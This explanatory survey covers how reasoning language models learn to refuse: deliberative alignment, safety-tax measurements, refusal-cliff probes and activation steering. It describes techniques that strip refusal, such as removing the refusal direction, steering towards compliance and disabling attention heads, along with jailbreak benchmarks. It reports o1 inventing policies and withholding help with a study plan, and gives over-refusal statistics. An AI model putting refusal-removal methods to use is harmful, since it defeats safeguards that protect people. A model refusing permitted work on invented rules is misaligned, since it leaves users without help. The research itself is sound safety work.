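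To explain the effect of training, researchers looked for neurons that matter to both safety and mathematics. They compared each harmful request with a version that states the user's bad intentions openly, which the model refuses much more often. They then selected the neurons whose activity was most increased by the open version. Setting these neurons to zero raised misalignment by 13.26 points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Mathematical accuracy fell by 18.19 points with the selected neurons zeroed, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. Since some neurons support both abilities, training that adjusts them for mathematics could disturb refusal.

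They measure this interference with a score called reciprocal activation shift:

RAS = 2 × S × M / (S + M)

Here S is how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests after training, and M is how much it grows on mathematics. RAS is high only when both are large. If S and M are both 0.4, RAS is 0.4. If they are 0.7 and 0.1, which have the same average, RAS is 0.175.

During training on GSM8K, RAS tracked changes in misalignment better than behavioural drift did, with an average correlation across four models of 0.65, against 0.23 for drift (measured by KL divergence). But drift did better in OLMo2-1B (0.89 against 0.71), and RAS did poorly in Phi-3.5-mini (0.30). In Mistral-7B the correlation for drift was −0.80, meaning that misalignment tended to be lower when the model had moved further. Each correlation comes from a few successive checkpoints of one model (eight for Qwen3-4B),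 so either measure could correlate with misalignment simply because both change steadily during training. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence that safety and mathematics share neurons, but it does not establish that this overlap causes the loss of refusal. Overlap is one of several proposed explanations for why models forget earlier training.

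## How do reasoning models learn to refuse, and when do they decide?

A chat-tuned model decides whether to refuse in its first few words, while a reasoning-trained model can decide at any point before its answer. OpenAI trained models to consult a written safety policy while they reason, and the first of these models gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Similar training usually makes smaller open models safer too, but it often weakens their reasoning or makes them refuse more harmless requests. Reasoning models also differ in when they decide. In one distilled model, the first sentence of the reasoning trace often determines whether it refuses, while in a model trained to reason about policy, the decision forms gradually.

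### Deliberative alignment

With ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the developer's rules from examples. The developer may have a written policy but uses it only to choose or score the responses, so the model never learns the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames this for some wrong refusals and unsafe answers, and blames the need to respond instantly for others. Its method teaches the policy itself:

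1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related requests along with the relevant part of the policy, and writes traces that refer to it. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, traces and answers. Since the prompt no longer contains the policy, the model has to learn to recall it as well as apply it.
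4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and answers, and the judge rewards answers that fit the policy.

Nobody has to write example traces or answers by hand. A developer could instead put the full policy in every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that this lengthens prompts and slows responses, and that the model may still miss the relevant passage.

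In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, its chat-tuned predecessor. The table shows the percentage of responses that were acceptable.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, harder set | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic conversations from real users | 94.5 | 98 |
| Harmless requests, standard set | 91 | 93 |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording (XSTest) | 92.4 | 94 |
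| Harmful requests with images | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images | 48 | 96 |

o1 also answered more of the harmless requests than GPT-4o, so its gain on the harder set did not come from refusing more of everything. But the two models differ in their general training as well as their safety training, so the table does not separate the effect of reasoning over a policy from the effect of newer safety data.

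Models that reason about policy can also invent one, an error that ordinary refusal training cannot produce. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 traces from the o1 family for deception and found 91 (fewer than one in a thousand) in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to draft a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be academic cheating. Because the monitor was checking for deception, it may have missed other kinds of invented policies.

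### From refusing to answering safely

The models that followed o1 still learned to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakness of this approach in OpenAI's o3, which answered one technical question in full but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. The model judged the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the content of the answer.

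For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the two stages of deliberative alignment but changed what they teach. The supervised examples now show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's helpfulness h and another scores its safety s, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

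r = h × s

For example, a dangerous but very useful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal that includes useful safe advice, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets 0.6. The reward therefore favors helping as far as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training, which is a much better comparison than one between GPT-4o and o1. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same when the request was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that rise is due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal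 with safety advice a higher one.

### Does the training carry over to open models?

Pathmanathan and Huang tried a less resource-intensive form of deliberative alignment on six chat-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven reasoning models acted as teachers and wrote traces with access to the policy. A safety classifier removed unsafe traces, and the students learned from the rest without seeing the policy.

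Larger teachers produced safer training data, but the students trained on it were not always safer. Weak teachers also reduced students' general performance. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had received an unsafe response on a single try received safe ones more than half of the time. The unsafe responses were closer, by KL divergence, to what the original chat model would have written, which suggests that the new training had added policy reasoning without fully replacing the old behaviour.

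To test whether that link was useful, they picked, from each set of eight responses, the one on which the student's activations least resembled the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but scores on two general tests also fell, by 8% and 11%. Picking the response the student was most certain of raised successful attacks by 46% to 87%. Selecting by activations still helped after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the inconsistency. These students are small and were trained with adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights and leave the original ones fixed. Some of the old behaviour may have survived for that reason, and OpenAI's full procedure could replace more of it.

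*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training a model to refuse directly made it rely on superficial features of the request. Training it instead to reason from written guidelines made it more resistant to kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

Models find it harder to refuse a harmful request when they have to infer the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful aim through a long text. Two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen refused every time the aim appeared in one place, but less reliably when they had to piece it together. They also refused many more of the harmless requests in XSTest than the original model did, 41.2% and 36.4% compared with 1.6%.

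### What safety training costs

The loss of reasoning ability after safety training is called the safety tax. Its size depends partly on the training data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes the main collections. DirectRefusal uses short, fixed refusals, SafeChain uses long safety traces from a stronger model, SAFEPATH trains only a short safety statement, and STAR-1 is a small, heavily filtered set. In ThinkSafe, the model writes its own refusal traces.

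Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much safety training reduces reasoning performance in s1.1-7B, the reasoning-trained Qwen that Yong and Bach also studied. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on three collections of about 1,000 examples each, including R1-ACT, whose traces assess whether a request is harmful before answering. They then repeated the training after s1.1-7B rewrote the same traces and answers in its own words.

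| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe responses, original wording (%) | Safe responses, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal and more than half for R1-ACT, with little change in safety. It did much less for STAR-1. Xie and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text causes much of the accuracy loss, because it pulls the model away from its usual way of writing. A further test with 600 DirectRefusal examples supports this, as accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% when the share of rewritten examples went from none to all. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original wording, but only to 60.1% with the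 rewritten data.

Some of the measured drop in reasoning scores after safety training may reflect whether a model finishes within the token limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, which is tight for a reasoning model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% of the chat model it came from.

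Training the model to refuse took very little data. Ten examples from any of the three collections raised the average share of safe responses from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that training only activated it. Yong and Bach's repair using 50 examples is consistent with this.

But a model can reach those scores by refusing too much. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless request in XSTest. It answered about half of them after training on the full DirectRefusal or STAR-1 set, and only 30.2% after training on ten STAR-1 examples. After training on the full R1-ACT set it answered 81.2%, because that set includes examples in which the model assesses a harmless request and then answers it. Xie and colleagues' ten-example sample of R1-ACT contained only harmful requests, and the model trained on it answered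 43.8%. A model that scores well on one safety test can also do poorly on another. The model trained on all of R1-ACT still gave harmful responses to 40.0% of the prompts in the BeaverTails benchmark, compared with 55.1% before training.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for needless refusals that also applies to chat-tuned models. Harmful training requests contain harmless phrases as well as harmful ones, and the model learns to associate both with refusal. It can then refuse a later request that shares only the harmless phrases. On this account, training needs to include harmless examples with similar wording, so that the model learns which part of the request matters.

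Reinforcement learning may better balance safety against false refusals. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that uses automatic checks to reward safe reasoning kept safety high and produced fewer false refusals than every competing method except SafeChain. It also improved safety in a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the tests at that size focused on harmful requests, so its effect on false refusals there is less certain.

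### How much does the trace decide?

If a model has made up its mind before it starts reasoning, different traces for the same request should lead to the same outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four open models. Their main dataset has 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, and for this test they added 500 more borderline ones. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. A judge that saw only the request and the answer gave each answer a compliance score:

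score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore gets an overall score of 0, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer gets 1.

They then compared two standard deviations, one across all the answers to a request and one across the answers that share a trace. Take a request with two traces and five answers to each. After trace A all five answers refuse, and after trace B all five comply fully:

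- Within each trace the scores are identical, so the average standard deviation is 0.
- Across all ten answers the mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

Here the trace fully determines whether an answer complies. If instead two of the five answers comply after trace A and three of the five after trace B, the standard deviation within each trace is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. That is almost the same as the 0.5 across all ten answers, so knowing the trace hardly helps predict whether an answer complies.

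The measured averages were as follows.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation across all answers | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed halved the variation in the distilled DeepSeek models' answers and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B's. Some of the halving could come from how the standard deviation is calculated. If just one of 25 answers complies, the standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20, but the average among answers that share a trace is 0.08, even if the trace had no influence on compliance. This effect cannot produce the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

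The most convincing cases are requests where about half of all answers are refusals, but the answers following any one trace all agree. If the trace had no effect and each answer had an even chance of refusing, the five answers from one trace would all agree one time in 16, and this would happen for all five traces in about one request in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found such requests in all four models.

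Low variation is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B refused many requests every time, but it may have either decided immediately or reasoned to the same conclusion in every trace.

### First sentence or gradual build-up

To find where in the trace the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests for each of two models, all with traces that clearly determine the outcome. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. Once all ten outcomes agree, the text up to that cut has settled the result.

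In the distilled Llama, the variation dropped sharply near the start and often disappeared after one sentence. Opening sentences with very similar meanings could lead to different outcomes. For one request, five openings taken from the model's own traces gave average compliance scores of 0.00, 0.07, 0.18, 0.87 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. The same openings, in the same order, gave 0.13, 0.15, 0.58, 1.00 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and may have learned from it which openings go with refusal, though nobody has run the test on R1 itself. Not every opening was decisive. For another request, one opening gave an average of 0.48, with the continuations split between refusing and complying.

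The variation in GPT-OSS-20B fell more gradually over the whole trace, which is consistent with the model comparing the request against a policy. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, which the distilled Llama did not receive. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of deliberation without all of its function. The two models also differ in size, architecture and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Still, it suggests that safety results from distilled models may not apply to models with fuller safety training.

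### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the decision in the model's activations instead of its text. They trained a linear probe on the activation vector h at the last token before the answer, to predict whether the model would refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned weights, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

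In poorly aligned models, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request. It then stayed high for most of the trace, at about the same level as in well-aligned models of the same family. It fell steeply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the trace, and the model went on to comply. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on safety tests, showed little or no drop, and in such models the probability sometimes rose at the end.

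The natural reading of a high plateau is that the model intends to refuse until the last moment, but it could also mean only that the model recognises the harm. The probe may partly detect harmfulness, because all the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and all the non-refusals from harmless ones. It was also trained only on the final position, so its readings in the middle of a trace are less certain than those at the end. The second reading would agree with Yong and Bach, who found that in most self-jailbreaking traces the model correctly described the request as harmful.

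It would also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies of the distilled Llama. One finds a cliff at the end of the trace, while the other finds that the first sentence often determines whether the model complies. An opening sentence can steer the model towards complying while its activations still register the harm. The coming answer then shows up in the activations at the closing markers, but the model doesn't change course there.

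Two further results suggest that the end of the trace itself affects whether a model refuses. Cutting the trace short reduced the cliff and made refusals more common. Yin and colleagues also found that a few attention heads lowered the refusal signal at the closing markers. Switching off 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

### Repairing the cliff with few examples

Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose safety data. For each training request, they subtracted the probe's score at the end of the trace from its score on the plateau. A request that scores 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end has a drop of 0.7, and one that stays at 0.9 has a drop of 0. They fine-tuned two distilled models on the 700 requests with the largest drops, 1.7% of a 40,000-example safety set, and compared the results with those from other selections from the same set. Each table cell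 gives the Llama model's result first and the Qwen model's second.

| Selection | Examples | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench (%) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
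| Safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
| Largest cliff | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement and lowered MMLU-Pro scores by a point or less. Training on the full set was still safer, especially against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The comparison lacks a group of 700 randomly chosen examples. Xie and colleagues got large gains from ten examples with no special selection, so 700 may have been enough more because these models learn to refuse easily than because the cliff is useful for choosing examples. Yin and colleagues also did not report how often the models refused needlessly.

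The safety tax here is far smaller than the one Xie and colleagues measured. Even training on 40,000 examples lowered scores by only 2.0 and 2.5 points. Yin and colleagues went through their data once, while Xie and colleagues went through theirs five times with a learning rate ten times as high. The models and safety data also differ, but evidently a reasoning model can learn to refuse without losing much of its reasoning ability.

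### Deciding before the trace begins

Deliberative alignment relies on the trace to reach the right decision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They found that three of DeepSeek's distilled models resisted WildJailbreak's attacks well with the trace disabled and poorly with it enabled. The models must therefore have learned to refuse, so a lack of safety data cannot fully explain their unsafe answers. As with Qwen3, however, the altered prompt used to disable the trace may itself cue them to refuse.

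The PreSafe method first trains a small classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse. During fine-tuning, an extra layer has to reproduce those predictions from the reasoning model's activations on the request, before the model writes any reasoning trace. This pushes the model to represent the decision early, and the layer is removed before the model is used. The model also learns to answer harmless requests with a trace and refuse harmful ones without one. The training set has about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests.

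The next table compares PreSafe with SafeChain and R2D, another method that trains reasoning about safety. Each cell shows the share of 500 harmless requests the model refused, then the share of 313 harmful requests it refused.

| Model | Original (%) | SafeChain (%) | R2D (%) | PreSafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.0 / 34.0 | 9.6 / 45.2 | 38.2 / 83.7 | 11.4 / 94.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.4 / 47.1 | 7.8 / 38.8 | 44.8 / 91.9 | 7.0 / 92.9 |
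| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 / 73.6 | 11.0 / 40.7 | 71.8 / 98.5 | 10.8 / 95.5 |

PreSafe refused either more harmful requests than R2D or nearly as many, and it refused far fewer harmless ones. On the two distilled models, it also kept mathematics and science scores close to the original, while R2D lowered them. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, not borderline ones like those in XSTest, so refusing 7% to 11% of them is still a lot.

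The early signal seems to matter most for disguised requests. After the same fine-tuning without the extra layer, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to refuse 11.2% of the plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 53.6% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. With the layer, it failed to refuse 5.4% and 18.8%. The six models that Chen and colleagues trained still failed to refuse between 14.0% and 24.8% of WildJailbreak requests, compared with at most 7.1% of StrongREJECT requests. A model that decides before its reasoning trace can use only what it recognises as it reads the request, and it may not recognise some of these requests as harmful without the reasoning that PreSafe is designed to skip.

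## Do interventions inside the model work as well on reasoning models?

Steering can work about as well on reasoning-trained models as on chat-tuned ones, but the results are less predictable. In one distilled model, steering along a single direction reversed 94% of refusals when the model wrote its reasoning trace under steering, but only 39% when the original trace was kept. Steering can also shorten a model's reasoning or make it backtrack more often. A direction that controls a chat-tuned model may do almost nothing in its reasoning-trained counterpart. When researchers taught three models to refuse with and without reasoning, the reasoning data made refusal easier to steer in one model and harder in another.

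### Finding a direction

Researchers usually find a steering direction, such as the refusal direction, by a method called difference-in-means. They record the activation vector at the same layer and position for each text in two contrasting sets, then subtract one average from the other. For refusal:

r = mean activation on refused requests − mean activation on answered requests

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) on refused requests and (2, 0) on answered ones. The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4). A new request with the activation (5, 5) lies near the refused average. Subtracting r once moves it to (2, 1), near the answered average. Removing its component along r instead gives (0.8, −0.6). Subtraction has an adjustable strength and can overshoot, while removal always leaves a component of zero along r.

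In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in chat-tuned models. Removing it reliably stopped the models from refusing and barely affected their general abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose team includes Arditi, built on this result to study reasoning-trained models.

Later work complicates the finding even for models that answer directly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies separate directions for refusing from lack of knowledge and refusing because a request is unsafe. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, and which one was added affected the reason the model gave. The size of the effect varied substantially between model families, so if steering works differently on two models, reasoning may not be the cause.

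### How much of a refusal the trace carries

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. They computed the steering direction from harmless requests and other harmful requests that the model refused, then pushed the activations towards the harmless side. They varied what happened to the reasoning trace across conditions.

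| Steering | Reasoning trace | Refusals reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0 |
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39 |
| On | Removed | 70 |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
| Off | Copied from the steered run | 48 |

When the original trace stays fixed, steering can change only how the model answers after that trace. The trace usually leads towards a refusal, and in 61 of the 100 cases this outweighed the steering. When the model writes a new trace under steering, the intervention also changes the text that the answer depends on. The last row isolates the effect of that text. Swapping in the new trace with no steering reversed 48 refusals, so the trace partly determines whether the model refuses.

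Refusal also depends partly on the activations, since the new traces reversed 94 refusals with steering but only 48 without it. Steering alone reversed 39. Even if no request appears in both groups, the two changes made separately reversed at most 87 refusals, so at least seven requests needed both.

The experiment has no condition that removes the trace without steering, so removal alone might account for some of the 70%. Removal seems unlikely to explain much, because Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models resisted attacks better with the trace disabled. The rates are also slightly inflated because they are the highest across the layers tested. The safety classifier that Yang and colleagues considered most reliable agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, and that error rate is too small to produce the gap between 39% and 94%.

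Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust to interventions on activations alone, but their 94% result counts against this as a general claim. Steering normally stays on while a model writes everything, including its trace, and under those conditions it worked on the distilled Llama 94% of the time. The rate was 39% only when a trace was saved from the unsteered model and the steered model was forced to use it. The researchers say that normal steering worked about as often as it typically does on chat-tuned models, but they base this on earlier studies and did not run a matched chat-tuned model.

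### Removing the refusal direction in four models

Removal worked less consistently for Yamaguchi and colleagues, who tried it on four models. They computed one direction from activations during the trace and another from activations at the end of the prompt. For both, they compared requests the model refused with requests it complied with, all from the same pool of harmful and borderline requests. This makes their directions more specific to refusal than directions computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests, which also capture harmfulness.

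The next table shows average compliance scores, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), on 24 requests that all four models had always refused.

| Model | Direction from the trace | Direction from the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Removal increased compliance in every model, but not completely. GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.56, largely because about 40% of its outputs never finished and were counted as zero. Some of these were stuck in loops or reduced to gibberish. The remaining outputs averaged about 0.94, so the intervention tended either to break the model or to disable its refusal, with little in between.

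Results on the full set of 487 test requests look much more decisive. With the direction from the trace, the share of requests counted as refused fell from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B. But a request counts as refused only if its average score is below 0.4, so a request with half its answers refusing and half complying fully, which averages 0.5, is not counted as refused.

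Both studies tested the distilled Llama using a direction measured at the end of the prompt, but their results were very different. Subtracting the direction reversed 94% of refusals in one study, whereas removing it in the other gave an average compliance score of only 0.29. The studies used different interventions, requests and scoring, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. In all four models, the directions from the prompt and from the trace had little in common, which suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction.

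Removal also damaged general ability more than it had in chat-tuned models. Scores on competition mathematics, hard science questions and a broad reasoning test typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. This may be the clearest difference from the 2024 result, but the cause may not involve refusal. A slight disturbance has many more chances to cause an error in a trace of thousands of tokens than in a short answer.

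### Refusal taught with and without reasoning

Those studies compare models whose training differs in many ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. One version of each model learned only the replies. Another also learned reasoning chains, written by GPT-4o, that explain why a request is safe or harmful. A third learned from pairs of better and worse replies, without reasoning.

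Before any steering, training on reasoning chains helped much more against StrongREJECT attacks than against WildJailbreak attacks. Compared with training on replies alone, it reduced the success rate of StrongREJECT attacks from 34.3% to 6.7% in Llama, from 31.0% to 7.9% in Gemma and from 7.4% to 4.3% in Qwen. On WildJailbreak, the two versions of each model differed by less than six percentage points. The reasoning versions also refused fewer harmless requests, with the rate in Gemma falling from 36.0% to 0.8%. But Nguyen and colleagues counted these refusals by searching for stock phrases. Yang and colleagues found that such a search caught only 36% of refusals in the distilled Llama, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to missed refusals.

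Nguyen and colleagues steered the models towards refusal by adding each model's refusal direction either at the "recognition" layers, where the direction is largest relative to the activations, or at the "execution" layers, where replacing the activations changes refusal most. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 general knowledge questions.

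| Model and training | Layers steered | Successful attacks (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, replies only | Recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma, with reasoning | Recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma, replies only | Execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma, with reasoning | Execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen, replies only | Recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
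| Qwen, replies only | Execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | Both | 32.4 → 30.8 | 64.5 → 59.0 |

Among the Gemma versions, steering worked best on the one trained with reasoning, cutting its attack success rate by 18.8 points without reducing accuracy. Steering had little effect on the Qwen version trained with reasoning, whose attack success rate rose, fell and rose again as the steering grew stronger. Llama was a poor candidate for steering with or without reasoning training. Moderate steering cut its accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% without reasoning training and from 31.5% to 24.5% with it, and doubling the strength left almost no correct answers in either version.

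The Qwen result has a simpler explanation than general resistance to steering. In that version, both groups of layers are near the end of the network, so anything added there can affect only the few layers that follow. Nguyen and colleagues did not steer its earlier layers. They also turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode only for the reasoning version, so the two versions differ in more than the new training data.

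Reasoning data did change how the models represent refusal. In all three models, the refusal direction from the reasoning version differed from those produced by the other two kinds of training, which resembled each other. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the reasoning version's direction rose gradually through the network instead of peaking in the middle layers. A developer who adds reasoning to a model's refusal training may therefore need to find a new direction and a different layer at which to apply it.

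### A bias that steering could not move

Liu and Sreedhar tested steering on cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. They wrote 470 test items covering 11 kinds of bias and measured the lure rate, the share of items on which the model gives the biased answer. They used a linear probe to find a steering direction and applied it to three kinds of bias to which the models were vulnerable.

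In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lure rate fell steadily from about 69% at one end of the steering range to 31% at the other, a difference of 37.5 points, with no incoherent outputs. The same procedure had no steady effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even though the probe could still detect the bias. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, and report that the lure rate varied by only 5.0 points across the full sweep.

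The distilled model was still biased enough to test steering on. Its overall lure rate was 25.5%, not far below the chat-tuned model's 33.2%, and it remained highly vulnerable to two of the biases. The larger OLMo pair would have been a worse test because the 32-billion-parameter Think model had a lure rate of only 0.4%, compared with 19.6% for Instruct.

Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to steering with a vector of standard length that stays fixed throughout. They do not rule out success with a strength calibrated to the model, a direction that changes during generation, steering at several layers at once or a nonlinear method. Calibration could matter a great deal, because a vector of length 5 is half as long as an activation of length 10 but a twentieth as long as one of length 100. In follow-up tests that steered the final answer, the intervention barely changed the model's output probabilities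 by one measure, so it may have been too weak to reveal anything.

Steering at a fixed strength can also fail on models that answer directly. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) tried to stop models from judging arguments by believability instead of validity. Steering raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 58.17% to 73.56%, but a fixed strength was ineffective in two other small models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The distilled Llama's failure is therefore not unique to reasoning-trained models, although the contrast with its chat-tuned counterpart is still striking.

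### Steering the reasoning process

Steering has worked better on how a model reasons. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the model's activations behind habits such as backtracking (dropping one approach for another), expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on examples. GPT-4o labelled these habits in reasoning traces from 500 tasks. For each habit, Venhoff and colleagues took the average activation where the habit appeared, subtracted the average over all the traces, and scaled the result to the size of a typical activation.

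They tested the directions on 50 new tasks in three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding a direction made the corresponding habit more common, and subtracting it made the habit less common. One of the three models was the distilled Llama that resisted bias steering, so it does respond to some directions. The results show only how often each habit appeared in traces of up to 1,000 tokens, not whether the changed reasoning led to better answers.

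Newer methods use similar directions to remove unnecessary checking. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREST, which finds attention heads whose activations distinguish straightforward steps from steps that verify or backtrack. After each step, CREST removes the verifying and backtracking direction from those heads' activations and restores the activations to their original length. This avoids choosing a steering strength for each model.

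CREST's token savings are better established than its accuracy gains. On the AIME 2025 competition, it cut the tokens used by about 23% in GPT-OSS-20B and 9% in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% in GPT-OSS-20B, a gain of only two problems out of 30, and stayed the same in the Qwen3 model. For the smallest distilled Qwen model, two reported sets of results on the same competition give accuracy gains of 10.0 and 3.3 points.

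Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction by editing text. The method uses a pair of trained models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, often with "Wait" or "But". At each point, he replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. The average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions became a fixed direction N. During reasoning, the software adds it at paragraph breaks:

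new activation = h + α × |h| × N

Here h is the original activation and |h| is its length. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. On the GSM8K word problems, the intervention cut the number of tokens Qwen3-1.7B generated by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. After a fitted conversion and a new choice of strength for each model, the same direction cut tokens by 30% to 35% on other MATH problems in Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters.

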